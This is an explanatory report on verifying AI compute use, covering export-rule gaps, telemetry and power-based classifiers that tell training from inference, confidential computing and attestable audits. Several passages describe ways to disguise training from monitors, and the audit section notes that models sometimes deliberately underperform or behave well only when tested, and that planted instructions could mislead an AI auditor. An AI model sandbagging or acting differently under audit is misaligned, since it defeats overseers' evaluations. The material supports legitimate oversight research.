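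An examiner could mostly check this rule from records. The limit depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, which the billing record shows. The operator doesn't have to estimate how efficiently the chips ran or decide whether they were training models or serving users. To check ownership, the examiner could compare the operator's files on a sample of large customers with company registers, annual accounts and the source of payments.

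An operator's records are weakest on ownership, because a company can hide its real owners behind several other companies. But not asking doesn't protect the operator. US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and it allows officials to infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. This gives operators a reason to keep better records, at least on who owns their customers.

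Dividing the work may still help a customer avoid the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100 chips from each of two unrelated operators, both data centers would apparently be below the limit, as long as they were not linked and had no other customers from the restricted countries.

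The rule also depends mainly on who the customer is rather than how risky its work is, so a British company could train a dangerous model in Malaysia without triggering the limit on remote access. BIS does make one exception based on the work itself, requiring no license for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online store uses to suggest products. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 5,000 chips and says it uses all of them for recommendations. The operator can confirm the retailer's identity, its owners and the number of chips. To find out whether some of the chips are being used to train a language model instead, the operator would have to trust the retailer, inspect the software or infer the answer from how the chips behave.

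## Can measurements show what the chips are doing?

Chips draw power and use memory differently depending on what they run, so an examiner can learn something about a workload without reading its code or data. This is called workload classification. Researchers mostly use it to tell training from inference, because governments have tied their reporting thresholds to training. Three studies from 2026 had good results on single chips and small servers. It is less clear how well the methods would work in a large data center, or against an operator that wants to hide something.

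### Why training and inference look different

When a language model runs inference, each token of text passes through the model once. This "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. This takes about four more operations per parameter, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

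Total energy use doesn't show whether a chip is training a model, because the chip could use the same amount running inference on three times as much text. The pattern of power use over time is more helpful. Training repeats a cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass, and an update to the model's parameters. The update mostly moves data to and from memory and leaves much of the arithmetic circuitry idle, so power dips briefly. When thousands of chips train one model, they also pause at the same moment to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power draw falls and rises about once a second.

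Inference is less regular. The chip processes a user's prompt in a burst of heavy arithmetic, then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it can fetch the model from memory. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the software adds and removes them as it goes.

Training also needs more memory than running a model. Running a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 14 gigabytes for the parameters. Training it commonly takes around 112 gigabytes, because the chip also has to store the calculated changes and a record of earlier ones. But just running a model with 56 billion parameters would also take 112 gigabytes, so a single memory reading is weak evidence that a chip is training a model.

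In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads on one type of chip and calculated how many operations each did per byte fetched from memory. About 35 percent fell within the range typical of training, so a classifier needs a series of readings.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

For their main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the server. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to some of Nvidia's most powerful data center chips. The chips were training a model in 867 of the runs and running inference in 352. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video processing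 and idle chips.

Software divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. The researchers fitted a random forest, a program that combines the results of hundreds of simple decision trees, to some of the runs and used it to classify the rest. It classified 98.2 percent of these windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the windows in which chips were training AI models and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. In a separate test, the researchers left out one chip model at a time when fitting the forest, and accuracy on the omitted model was always above 99 percent.

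The second study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), measured a chip from the outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, at 10 million readings per second, while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and performed 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from other AI work. It was 97 percent accurate on language models that were not in its training data. The update at the end of each training cycle was especially easy to recognize.

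Both teams also disguised some of their training as other work. The classifiers still caught most of it, but detection fell for some disguises that they had not encountered before:

| | Detection of most disguised training | Detection in the hardest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | At least 99.6% when several chips worked together | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four disguises | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

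The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Once Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. An examiner should therefore worry most about disguises that nobody has studied yet, which the published accuracy figures can't include.

### Checking chips against a declaration

The third study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), doesn't require predicting what prohibited work will look like. It tests a version of a 2024 proposal by Scher and Thiergart, in which an inspector would review an operator's code once while recording the chips' power draw, and afterward only check that the power stayed close to the recording. In Kimpson's version, the operator declares what the chip will run, and software learns from recordings of the current what that work looks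 like. The software then flags anything different, without having been given any examples of training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work consisted of a small language model reading prompts, the same model writing text, and an idle chip. On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training in the declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It found all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (An alarm was already active when 47 of them began.)

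The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, though the period is too short to rule out a true rate of several an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would come to about 5,700 an hour in a data center with 50,000 chips.

A bank examiner checks a bank's statement against independent evidence, such as a letter from the borrower. The examiner only needs to see whether the two match, without guessing how the bank might be lying. Similarly, in Kimpson's method, the inspector compares the operator's declaration with the current in the power cable, and any mismatch needs an explanation.

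But the borrower's letter gives the debt in dollars, while an inspector can interpret a trace of electric current only by comparing it with a recording of the same work. In this respect the method is more like checking a signature against the specimen a customer gave the bank, and it is only as reliable as the recording used for comparison.

Kimpson found that the method depends heavily on these reference recordings. When recordings of the idle chip were missing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that, but other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without any outward sign. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, cover every declared workload, and regularly test the monitor on work they know to be training. They should also record on several days, because in one check a monitor using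 references from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

These requirements suit an AI developer that runs a few stable services on its own chips. A cloud company would find them much harder to meet, because its customers would have to make the declarations and inspectors might need new recordings whenever a customer changed its software. Kimpson didn't test how the effort grows with the number of workloads.

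An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm correctly stayed on almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't show that anyone broke the rules.

### Why most alarms could be false

A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time can still be wrong about most of its alarms if training is rare. Suppose an examiner collects 100,000 windows from chips that are supposed to be running inference, and 1 percent of the windows contain hidden training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag 98.9 percent of the 1,000 training windows, or 989. It would also wrongly flag 3.06 percent of the other 99,000, or about 3,029. Only 989 of the 4,018 alarms, about a quarter, would be right.

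The result depends on how common training is:

| Windows that contain training | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

In the study itself, 97.4 percent of the alarms were right, but more than half of the windows contained training. The lower half of the table would apply to an examiner looking for a rare violation.

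A large data center with 50,000 chips would also produce these 100,000 windows in one minute, since each chip produces two 30-second windows a minute. That would mean 3,000 false alarms a minute, far more than anyone could investigate.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the 1 percent example, only 11 of the nearly 96,000 windows that the classifier didn't flag would be training. That is reassuring if nobody is disguising the work, but the miss rate would be much higher for the disguises that were hardest to detect.

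The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, so the examiner can also choose the threshold that raises an alarm. A cloud company might set a high threshold to avoid bothering honest customers, while a regulator looking for one secret run might prefer a low one and would then need an easy way to sort through the extra alarms.

### Taking more readings

One way to do that is for the examiner to act only when the classifier flags two windows in a row. If the errors in the two windows were independent, the chance of two false alarms would be 3.06 percent of 3.06 percent, or about 0.09 percent. In the 1 percent example, this rule would leave about 978 true alarms and 93 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be right.

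In practice the errors aren't independent. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, each window shared half of its readings with the next. Even windows that don't overlap tend to be misclassified together, because one workload can span many of them. If a company runs a job all night that resembles training, the classifier may flag it in every window. If all the false alarms came from jobs like that, checking a second window wouldn't remove any of them. A second check may also miss training that the first one missed, since it may still look like other work an hour later.

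Measuring more chips doesn't necessarily help either. Chips working on the same job behave alike, so a thousand alarms from them may provide little more evidence than one.

Repeated readings remove errors caused by brief coincidences, such as a few seconds in which users' requests happen to arrive at regular intervals. An examiner could make the readings more useful by judging whole jobs instead of single windows and by spacing the readings over several days. For jobs that always look suspicious, the examiner needs a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's network traffic or explanation. Bank examiners use a list of late loans similarly, to decide which files to open.

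### Who owns the sensor?

Rahman and Tajdari's readings take almost no resources to collect, but they come from software that the operator controls. Whether that matters depends on whom the examiner suspects. If a cloud company's customer may be training in secret, the company's readings could be good evidence, because the company usually has no reason to hide what the customer is doing. If the suspect is an AI developer with its own cluster, the readings aren't independent evidence, because they come from the party under examination.

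Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold in the second case only if the operator can't alter the readings. They call for tamper-resistant hardware to take the readings, signatures to protect them on the way to the examiner, and a way to verify the monitoring software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that the chip sign its measurements with a secret key, a method related to attestation. The examiner could then be more confident that the readings came from the right chip.

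A probe owned by the examiner avoids the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that it would need its own regulation, protection against tampering, physical access to the chips, and probably continuous on-site monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment still to be developed or identified.

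The amount of data could also be a problem. At two bytes per reading, 50,000 probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's would produce a terabyte every second. But the two found that their classifier worked nearly as well with one reading in 256, which would cut the total to about 4 gigabytes a second.

Recording less would also help protect trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their once-a-second readings contain no code, training data or model weights. Faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. An operator with nothing to hide from the examiner might therefore still reasonably object to a very fast probe.

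The examiner could also leave the operator's telemetry in place and test it with a few independent meters. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale by plugging a desktop computer into a power meter. During ordinary workloads, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the chip reported. But other parts of the computer drew varying amounts of power, so predictions of wall power from the chip's readings were typically off by about 38 watts. A similar comparison in a data center would be better at exposing large falsehoods than small ones.

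### From one chip to a data center

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once, and the other two experiments used only one. The largest training runs use many thousands. One meter on the power supply of a whole hall would be more practical, but it would show only the chips' total power use.

A large training run could stand out clearly in the total power draw, because chips that train a model together work in step. If 10,000 chips reduce their power at the same moment, the total drops 10,000 times as much as the power of one chip. But if they fluctuate independently, the fluctuations partly cancel out, and the total varies only about 100 times as much as the power of one chip.

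*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation. A program searched the power readings for the rhythm of training, roughly one cycle a second, and tracked it as it sped up or slowed down. In five-minute recordings it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent when the data center was mainly running inference.

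The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary electricity meters record too infrequently for this. About 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated disguised training. In the hardest case, the program missed it in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Although the recordings weren't independent, combining a whole day of them let the program catch 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. But for 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up, and watching for longer wouldn't have helped. In a small experiment on a real chip, training a model equally well with this disguise took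 about 93 percent more computing.

All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. The researchers based the simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to design the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against recordings from a real data center, which companies keep private. Real data centers may run more jobs with a regular rhythm than the simulation includes, such as processing a large batch of documents, and the program could mistake them for training. If the rules allowed small training runs but not large ones, the program might detect both but be unable to tell them apart.

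An examiner would therefore also want to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that power readings are poor evidence of this. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy for one operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format, so chips could use the same amount of energy to do very different amounts of arithmetic.

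The researchers asked how much undeclared work could go unnoticed if the examiner had a perfect power meter and could verify the number format of the declared work. They showed experimentally that it was at least 41 percent of the chip's capacity, and calculated that it could be as much as 116 percent. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because a chip performs some kinds of operation faster than others.)

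Measurements could lower the worst case to 5.9 percent, but only if the examiner re-ran the declared work on separate chips and knew the clock speed of the original ones. No method of observing that speed is ready for use. The figure also depends on assumptions about the hidden work.

Nobody has extended this calculation to a whole data center. If the 5.9 percent figure held for 50,000 chips, it would equal the capacity of 2,950 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than twice the European Union's threshold. To rule out a hidden run of that size, an examiner would still need other evidence, such as the operator's chip-hour records.

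### Knowing the type of work but not its purpose

Classification is most useful in combination with those records. The bill of the start-up that rented 20,000 chips suggests that it performed about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training took up 80 percent of the chips' time, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 79.7 percent of the windows, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the chips also worked equally efficiently on everything and the start-up hadn't disguised anything, an examiner could conclude that training one or more models took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Errors that make a single alarm unreliable matter much less for this kind of estimate.

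The classifier would be little help in checking the Chinese retailer that says it uses its chips only for recommendations, a use the new US export rule exempts. Recommendation software often relies on AI models that need training, so the classifier would correctly detect training whether the retailer was building one of those or a language model. A more specialized classifier might distinguish the two kinds of training, but none of the three chip studies tested this. Kimpson's method might show that the retailer had departed from its declared work, if inspectors had good recordings of that work.

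Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about international agreements. They think classification could play a valuable part but is too coarse to enforce a rule against particular kinds of AI development or use. Training a model to design medicines could produce almost the same power readings as training a similar model to design toxins. During inference, a chip may use about as much power to write a computer virus as to write a short story. To tell the difference, an examiner would need to see the code, the data or the model's output, and the customer may keep all three in memory that the operator can't read.

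## What does confidential computing hide from an examiner, and what can it prove?

With confidential computing, the hardware runs a customer's workload in protected memory that the cloud company can't read, so the company can't give an examiner much of the evidence it otherwise could. But the same hardware can also sign a statement about the workload, which the customer could use to prove a particular fact to an examiner without handing over any code or data.

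### How a server keeps its operator out

Suppose the AI start-up from the earlier examples rents a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Normally, the operator's hypervisor could read the memory of the start-up's virtual machine, where the model and its users' prompts sit unencrypted. To prevent this, the server needs a central processor from Intel or AMD that can shield a virtual machine from the hypervisor, and AI chips that can join the shielded area. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the parts work together:

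1. The operator switches the AI chips to confidential mode and restarts them. Each chip checks that Nvidia has signed its built-in software before running it.
2. The hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine. The central processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.
3. While the virtual machine loads, the processor measures its software by calculating a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
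4. The virtual machine and each AI chip agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them. They use a method that lets both sides derive the same key even if someone is listening.
5. The processor and the AI chips sign reports about their identity and software. These reports are the attestation.
6. The start-up, or a service it trusts, checks the reports. If they are in order, it sends the virtual machine the keys that unlock its model and data.

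The AI chips can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so data travels through a shared staging area, where the operator can see it only in encrypted form. Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between them, but older Hopper chips leave those links unencrypted when eight chips work together.

The attestation depends on a private key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither the chip's software nor the server that houses the chip can read this key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks that the recipient of an attestation should make. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hash must match that of software the recipient trusts, and the report must contain a random number that the recipient has just sent.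 Without the random number, an operator could replay an old report from when the server was running trusted software.

The operator still controls the building, so it can cut the server's power or network connection at any time. This would stop the workload without revealing it, because the server destroys the keys when it shuts down the virtual machine or resets a chip.

### What the operator can still see

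Cloud companies advertise their lack of access to customer data as a benefit. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of the legal questions, reviews what the largest companies tell customers. Microsoft says it can't access a customer's unencrypted data when the customer turns on confidential computing. Amazon says its staff can maintain its confidential machines only through a narrow set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

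An examiner who relied on the operator would therefore have the following evidence:

| Information | Can the operator see it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payments | Yes | The operator has to send a bill |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | The operator assigns the machines |
| Power use | Yes | Meters work outside the protected memory |
| Volume and destination of network traffic | Yes | The traffic crosses the operator's network |
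| Basic health of the chips | Yes | The chips still report it |
| Detailed performance counters | No | The chips turn them off |
| Code and training data | No | The hardware encrypts them during use |
| Model weights | No | The hardware encrypts them during use |
| Prompts and outputs | No | The customer can encrypt them before they leave the protected memory |

The billing record would still give the estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the start-up's 20,000 chips. But the operator would have fewer chip readings to check the assumption that the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed.

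Nvidia's chips have counters that record in detail how a program uses the hardware. Someone could use them to infer what a customer is doing, so Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode but leaves them on in a separate mode for software developers. Most servers also contain a small management computer that lets technicians check the AI chips remotely, including their temperature and performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode reduces the information available this way to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail".

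They don't list the readings that remain, so it is unclear how well an operator could still run a classifier based on telemetry. A monitoring program inside the customer's virtual machine could probably collect the missing readings, but the customer would have to agree to install it.

Confidential computing affects power readings less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off. Energy use stayed the same or fell slightly, because the chips spent more time waiting for encrypted data. Inspectors should therefore still be able to classify workloads by their power use, although those who compare a chip's power draw with reference recordings might need to make new recordings in confidential mode.

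### How common is it in 2026?

Nobody appears to have published the share of AI chips or large AI workloads that use confidential computing. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025) announced a global survey that an industry group promoting the technology had commissioned from the research firm IDC. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 77 percent of the surveyed organizations were more likely to consider confidential computing because of the EU's DORA regulation. That figure measures interest in the technology, which many of those organizations may never use for AI.

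Companies sell confidential computing for AI. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with AI chips and quotes a customer that uses them to process records of work discussions. ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* describes confidential AI as "moving beyond niche deployment". But the newest products have only been in use for a short time. Corvex, a cloud company, began offering confidential computing on servers with Nvidia's B200 chips in March 2026 and called itself one of the first to do so, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*.

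Confidential computing's effect on speed used to be a strong argument against it. Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured inference on B200 chips lost only about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, the work done per second. Nvidia measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent on the newer B300. Both sources have a commercial interest in low figures, since Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. But they also report losses of 30 to 40 percent with standard software not adapted to confidential computing, so a customer without specialist engineers might see much larger losses.

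Training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight chips, all of it from encrypting the results that the chips exchange. At that rate, the start-up would lose the work of 2,000 to 2,600 of its 20,000 chips. The real loss could be larger. A confidential virtual machine can contain at most eight Blackwell chips, so the start-up would need 2,500 of them, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much encrypting traffic between servers slows training. Nvidia's next generation of chips should make this easier. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Vera Rubin system that protects 72 chips as a single unit.

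An AI developer that trains on its own cluster also has less reason to use confidential mode, since it would mostly be hiding its work from itself, though it might still want protection against dishonest employees or thieves. For inference on rented machines, the mode adds little overhead and solves a real problem for customers. But in *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) wrote in April that he expected the leading AI companies to offer confidential inference "soon", which suggests it was not yet a standard product. The mode is therefore probably still uncommon in the largest training runs and more common in inference.

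An examiner could get a much better figure for any one operator. The operator has to switch each chip to confidential mode, so it should know how many chips are in that mode and which customers rent them.

### An audit that runs in protected memory

The customer can offer attestation in place of the access that the operator has lost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that attestation could let outside auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) worked out a procedure for this and built a prototype.

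Suppose an examiner has 1,000 secret questions that test whether a model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The examiner doesn't want the start-up to see the questions, because it could train the model to refuse exactly those. The start-up doesn't want the examiner to have the model, because a leak could destroy its business. Under a procedure like Schnabl and colleagues', they could proceed as follows:

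1. Both sides agree on a program to run the audit. Its source code is public, so each side can build the program and calculate its hash.
2. A server starts the program in protected memory. The program creates a public key for receiving secrets, and the hardware signs a report that contains this key and the program's hash.
3. Both sides check the report. The examiner then encrypts the questions and the grading software for the program, and the start-up encrypts the model.
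4. The program unlocks everything inside the protected memory, puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
5. The program releases only the final score and a signed report with the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading software. It then shuts down.

If the score is 12 harmful answers out of 1,000, the examiner learns that number and which model was tested. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the score can't reveal much about a model that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The start-up learns no more about the questions than the score reveals.

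The start-up could still cheat by submitting a harmless model for the audit and serving a different one to its users. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues require the server that answers users to produce its own attestation containing the hash of the audited model. Because any change to the model changes the hash, and the hash can't show whether the change matters, the start-up would need a new audit, or some proof of how the two versions are related, after every change.

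The audit is also only as good as its test questions. Schnabl and colleagues mention that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests. If the start-up's model recognized the audit and behaved well only during it, the hardware would sign a score that was correctly computed but misleading about the model's usual behavior.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are protected virtual machines without AI chips. It ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests through an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory. On a general knowledge test, the model answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for an uncompressed version on an ordinary AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in an enclave, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores, and $0.12 on the AI chip.

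The audit cost about 48 times as much as normal inference. Protection accounted for a factor of only 2.2, and the rest came from running the audit without an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues thought confidential AI chips could reduce the total to about five times the normal cost. Later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest it could be lower still, but these exclude the time needed to start the virtual machine and check its attestation.

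### What else a customer could prove

Three prototypes from 2026 apply the same idea to other facts. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proves how a model was produced. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a safety filter ran. In Rowstron's system, an AI model inspects private code and answers questions about it.

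| Prototype | What the signed statement covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Which data and settings produced a model | Up to 5.6% more time to train a small model, and up to 2.3% more to fine-tune larger ones |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether a named filter checked an answer | 25–38% more time, and 18.5 times the hourly price of the machine |
| Rowstron | How an AI auditor answered a question about private code | 20–85 minutes per audit |

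Chantasantitam and colleagues come closest to showing what a customer used an operator's chips to train, which the operator's records don't settle. Their program runs inside a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 chip. It hashes the training data, the settings, the model's design and the finished model, and includes the hashes in the attestation.

A large dataset won't fit into protected memory, so it has to stay on a disk that the operator could tamper with. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes into a single value. It also includes each record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records changes the value. For the small model in the table, this added about 24 minutes to a training run of almost seven hours. When the data did fit into memory, the extra time was negligible. Both measurements exclude the slowdown from confidential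 mode itself.

That small model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on one chip. The researchers leave proofs of multi-machine training to future work. Ansari likewise ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the methods that international treaties would need.

Many data centers also have older AI chips that lack a confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model in the protected memory of an ordinary processor, which sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected AI chip. The processor repeats a random sample of the chip's calculations to catch cheating. This protects the accuracy of the result but doesn't hide the calculations done on the AI chip.

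Jin and colleagues tested their system with an AI agent, a program that can use software tools and send messages on its owner's behalf. They altered the filter, the attestation and the agent's answers, and the checks detected every change. Most of the extra cost came from needing a larger machine, because everything in the protected area has to stay in memory.

Such a proof may give little assurance that answers are safe. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. A valid attestation would prove that this filter had checked an answer, but about half of all unsafe answers would pass the check. The filter's code is public, so a dishonest developer could also practice until it found a way past the filter. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

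Rowstron's system can handle vaguer questions, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes. An outsider sends questions to the AI auditor, which searches the private files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits about the code.

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When he paired each program with the wrong paper, the system reported every mismatch. But 18 of its answers to more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, changed between the two rounds even though the code was the same. An examiner should therefore treat its answers as opinions. The hardware can prove which auditor gave an opinion and which files it read, but not that the opinion is right.

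This prototype is also the furthest from practical use. Rowstron simulated the protected memory and used one of Google's models over the internet, so parts of the code that was meant to stay private went to Google. The code's owner could also plant instructions in a file to mislead the auditor, but would risk leaving evidence because Rowstron's system keeps a signed record of every file the auditor reads.

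### What the examiner has to trust

A valid attestation is strong evidence only if the chip makers have kept their signing keys secret, because anyone who obtained one could sign false reports that would pass every check. On the start-up's server, the examiner would have to trust both Nvidia and the maker of the central processor.

Sometimes the hardware vendor is also the operator. The prototypes of Schnabl and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues ran on Amazon's own system, so Amazon vouched for the software. Amazon's word is reasonable evidence about one of its customers. It would be weaker evidence if the examiner were investigating Amazon itself, like a letter from a bank, rather than from the borrower, confirming what the borrower owes.

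Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different vendors, so that each party can rely on the hardware it trusts. But the model would then be on several protected machines, and a flaw in any of them could leak it.

Countries that don't trust each other's chip makers might prefer a method that doesn't rely on the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an inspector records hashes of all the traffic that enters and leaves a data center. The operator must later show that the work it declared accounts for this traffic. The method doesn't address undeclared data centers.

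The examiner must also trust the measured program. The hardware measures only the software loaded at the start, so anything that arrives later goes unmeasured unless that software measures it. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's private agent arrives after the measurement, so it might use any flaw in the filter program to bypass the filter without changing the hash. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions, since these can't run code of their own.

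Even a flawless program proves little unless the examiner knows what its hash stands for. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to publish the hashes of programs, models and datasets with known properties. For a program, the authority can read the source code, build it and check that the result has the same hash. This takes skill, and someone has to repeat it for every new version.

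The Chinese retailer that says it uses 5,000 chips only for product recommendations could prove that all its servers ran a particular version of a popular training program. But the same program could also train a language model, so the hash wouldn't prove the retailer's claim. The retailer would have to use software that could train only recommendation models, or also prove which model design and settings it had used. The examiner would then need an expert to confirm that the design was for recommendations.

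A dataset's hash has the same limitation. It can prove that the retailer trained on the same files an auditor had approved, but if no auditor has seen the files, the examiner learns nothing about their contents from the hash.

Researchers with physical access to machines have broken some of these protections. Nvidia doesn't claim to stop "sophisticated physical attacks", and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security analysis. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence about an operator, which owns the machines and decides who can touch them. It is most convincing when the examiner is checking a customer that rents machines from an independent operator and never enters the building. For an AI developer with its own cluster, the examiner would also want seals, cameras or a few servers under the examiner's own control.

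### How an attestation compares with a loan file

A sound attestation is stronger evidence, for the fact it covers, than almost anything in a loan file. A borrower can forge an invoice and an appraiser can overvalue a building, but the start-up can't produce a signed report for a program that never ran without breaking the hardware or stealing a key. The examiner can also verify the report quickly (about 5 milliseconds in Jin and colleagues' test), whereas confirming a borrower's debt may take weeks of correspondence.

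But a loan file contains many documents that people wrote for different purposes, so an examiner who opens it to check the collateral may also notice that the borrower has been selling equipment to make its payments. An attestation contains only what someone decided in advance to measure. If the audit's questions were about pathogens, the signed score gives no information about the model's ability to attack computer networks. The examiner would need a new audit to find out, because the program released only the score and then erased its memory, leaving no answers to search for clues.

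An attestation also covers only the machines that produce it. Suppose the start-up provides valid reports for 2,400 of its 2,500 servers, all showing an approved program. The other 100 servers contain 800 chips, which on the earlier assumptions could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a quarter of the European Union's threshold. The operator's records would show that the start-up had rented those servers, so the examiner would know which reports were missing. But if the operator had left chips out of its records, the examiner could not tell from those records that any reports were missing.

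The start-up also has to cooperate. The operator can't attest to the start-up's model, because the operator has neither the model nor the keys. It could require the start-up to provide an attestation as a condition of renting large numbers of chips, much as a bank requires accounts from a borrower before lending. Without that condition in the contract, an examiner who wanted the start-up to run an audit would need its consent or the legal power to compel it.

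## Does the law let an examiner look at customers' computing?

US law lets bank examiners read almost anything a bank holds about its customers. No comparable law gives examiners access to the data that customers keep on a cloud company's machines. Congress could probably give examiners access to usage figures without much legal difficulty, but letting them read customers' code, data or prompts would raise constitutional questions that the courts have not answered.

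### Why bank examiners may read customers' records

An examiner of a national bank may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 481. Appointment of examiners*. A loan is one of the bank's affairs, so the examiner can read the borrower's tax returns in the loan file. If a company affiliated with the bank turns an examiner away, the Comptroller of the Currency can fine the bank up to $5,000 a day.

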